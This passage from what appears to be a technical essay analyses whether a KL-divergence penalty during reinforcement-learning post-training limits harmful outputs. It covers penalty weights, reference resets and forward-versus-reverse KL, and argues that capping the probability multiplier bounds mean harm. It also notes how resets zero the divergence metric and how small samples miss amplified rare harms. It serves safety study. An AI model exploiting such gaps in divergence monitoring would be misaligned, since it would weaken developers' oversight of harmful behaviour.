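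A penalty makes divergence costly but doesn't cap it. Any policy that scores at least as well as the base policy on the penalised objective satisfies

KL ≤ β × gain in mean reward,

because otherwise the penalty would outweigh the gain. With a penalty weight of 0.005, as in most of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs, β is 200, so one unit of reward can pay for up to 200 nats. Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty no longer restrained it, while a penalty strong enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard cap for the whole conversation.

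The penalty also does very little during light optimisation, when the divergence is still tiny. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting, quadrupling the penalty weight from 0.0025 to 0.01 hardly changed how fast formatting increased at first, although it roughly halved the eventual increase. Early on, the learning rate and the number of steps keep the push small.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a finite divergence guarantees that any outcome impossible under the base policy remains impossible, but almost no response is impossible for a language model.

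Published methods for training models to reason have loosened the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from that point anyway. It uses automatic checks of the final answer instead of a learned reward model, which removes one source of error but leaves everything except the answer unscored.

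*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another approach, ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy because the penalty accumulated against a fixed reference eventually stalls training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference and the optimiser when test scores drop suddenly, or when gains level off and the KL divergence spikes. This can restore progress, but it also returns the measured divergence to zero while the policy stays as far from the original base as before. Anyone using KL as a warning therefore needs to track the distance from the original base separately.

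*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) measures the base policy's divergence from the new policy, rather than the reverse, so that training can reach successful strategies that were rare at the start. This also loosens the limit on rare harms. At 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-million event could rise to 9.5%, compared with 1.2% when the divergence is measured the other way. These papers describe research methods and don't establish what the largest developers do. The 2026 experiments by Soubki and colleagues and by Wang, Zhang and colleagues still used a small penalty.

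### The version that survives

The argument works much better if the developer limits how much the push can multiply the probability of any response. Let c(y) be the harm from response y, which may be zero but never negative, and let W be the largest factor by which any response's probability grows. Then

mean harm after the push ≤ W × mean harm under the base policy.

The result follows because each response's contribution to the mean harm grows by at most a factor of W. It holds for harms of any severity, including ones nobody has thought of. W is 1/q for a quantilizer, at most N for best-of-N, and at most exp(βR) for a tilt, where R is the range of the reward. A quantilizer that keeps the top 90.5% of responses diverges from the original system by 0.1 nats, but it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 1.1 in a million.

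These factors multiply when tilts are repeated. In the London example, one tilt of strength 0.1 raises the mean harm by at most a factor of 1.22, two by at most 1.49 and ten by at most 7.4. If a developer will accept 50% more harm than the base policy causes, two such tilts could use up almost all of that allowance. The base policy's mean harm, including harm from rare disasters as well as common faults, must also be acceptable.

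This version of the argument covers exact reweighting by a reward with a known range. Training a network doesn't guarantee the same limit, because changes to shared parameters can multiply a response's probability by more than exact reweighting would. A developer can still sample responses from the trained model and compare each one's probability with its probability under the base policy. If a one-in-a-million event had risen to 1.2%, about 12 of every 1,000 responses would show it, and those responses would be about 12,000 times as likely as before on average. An increase that large would stand out if the total divergence were only 0.1 nats. But if the event had risen to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time.
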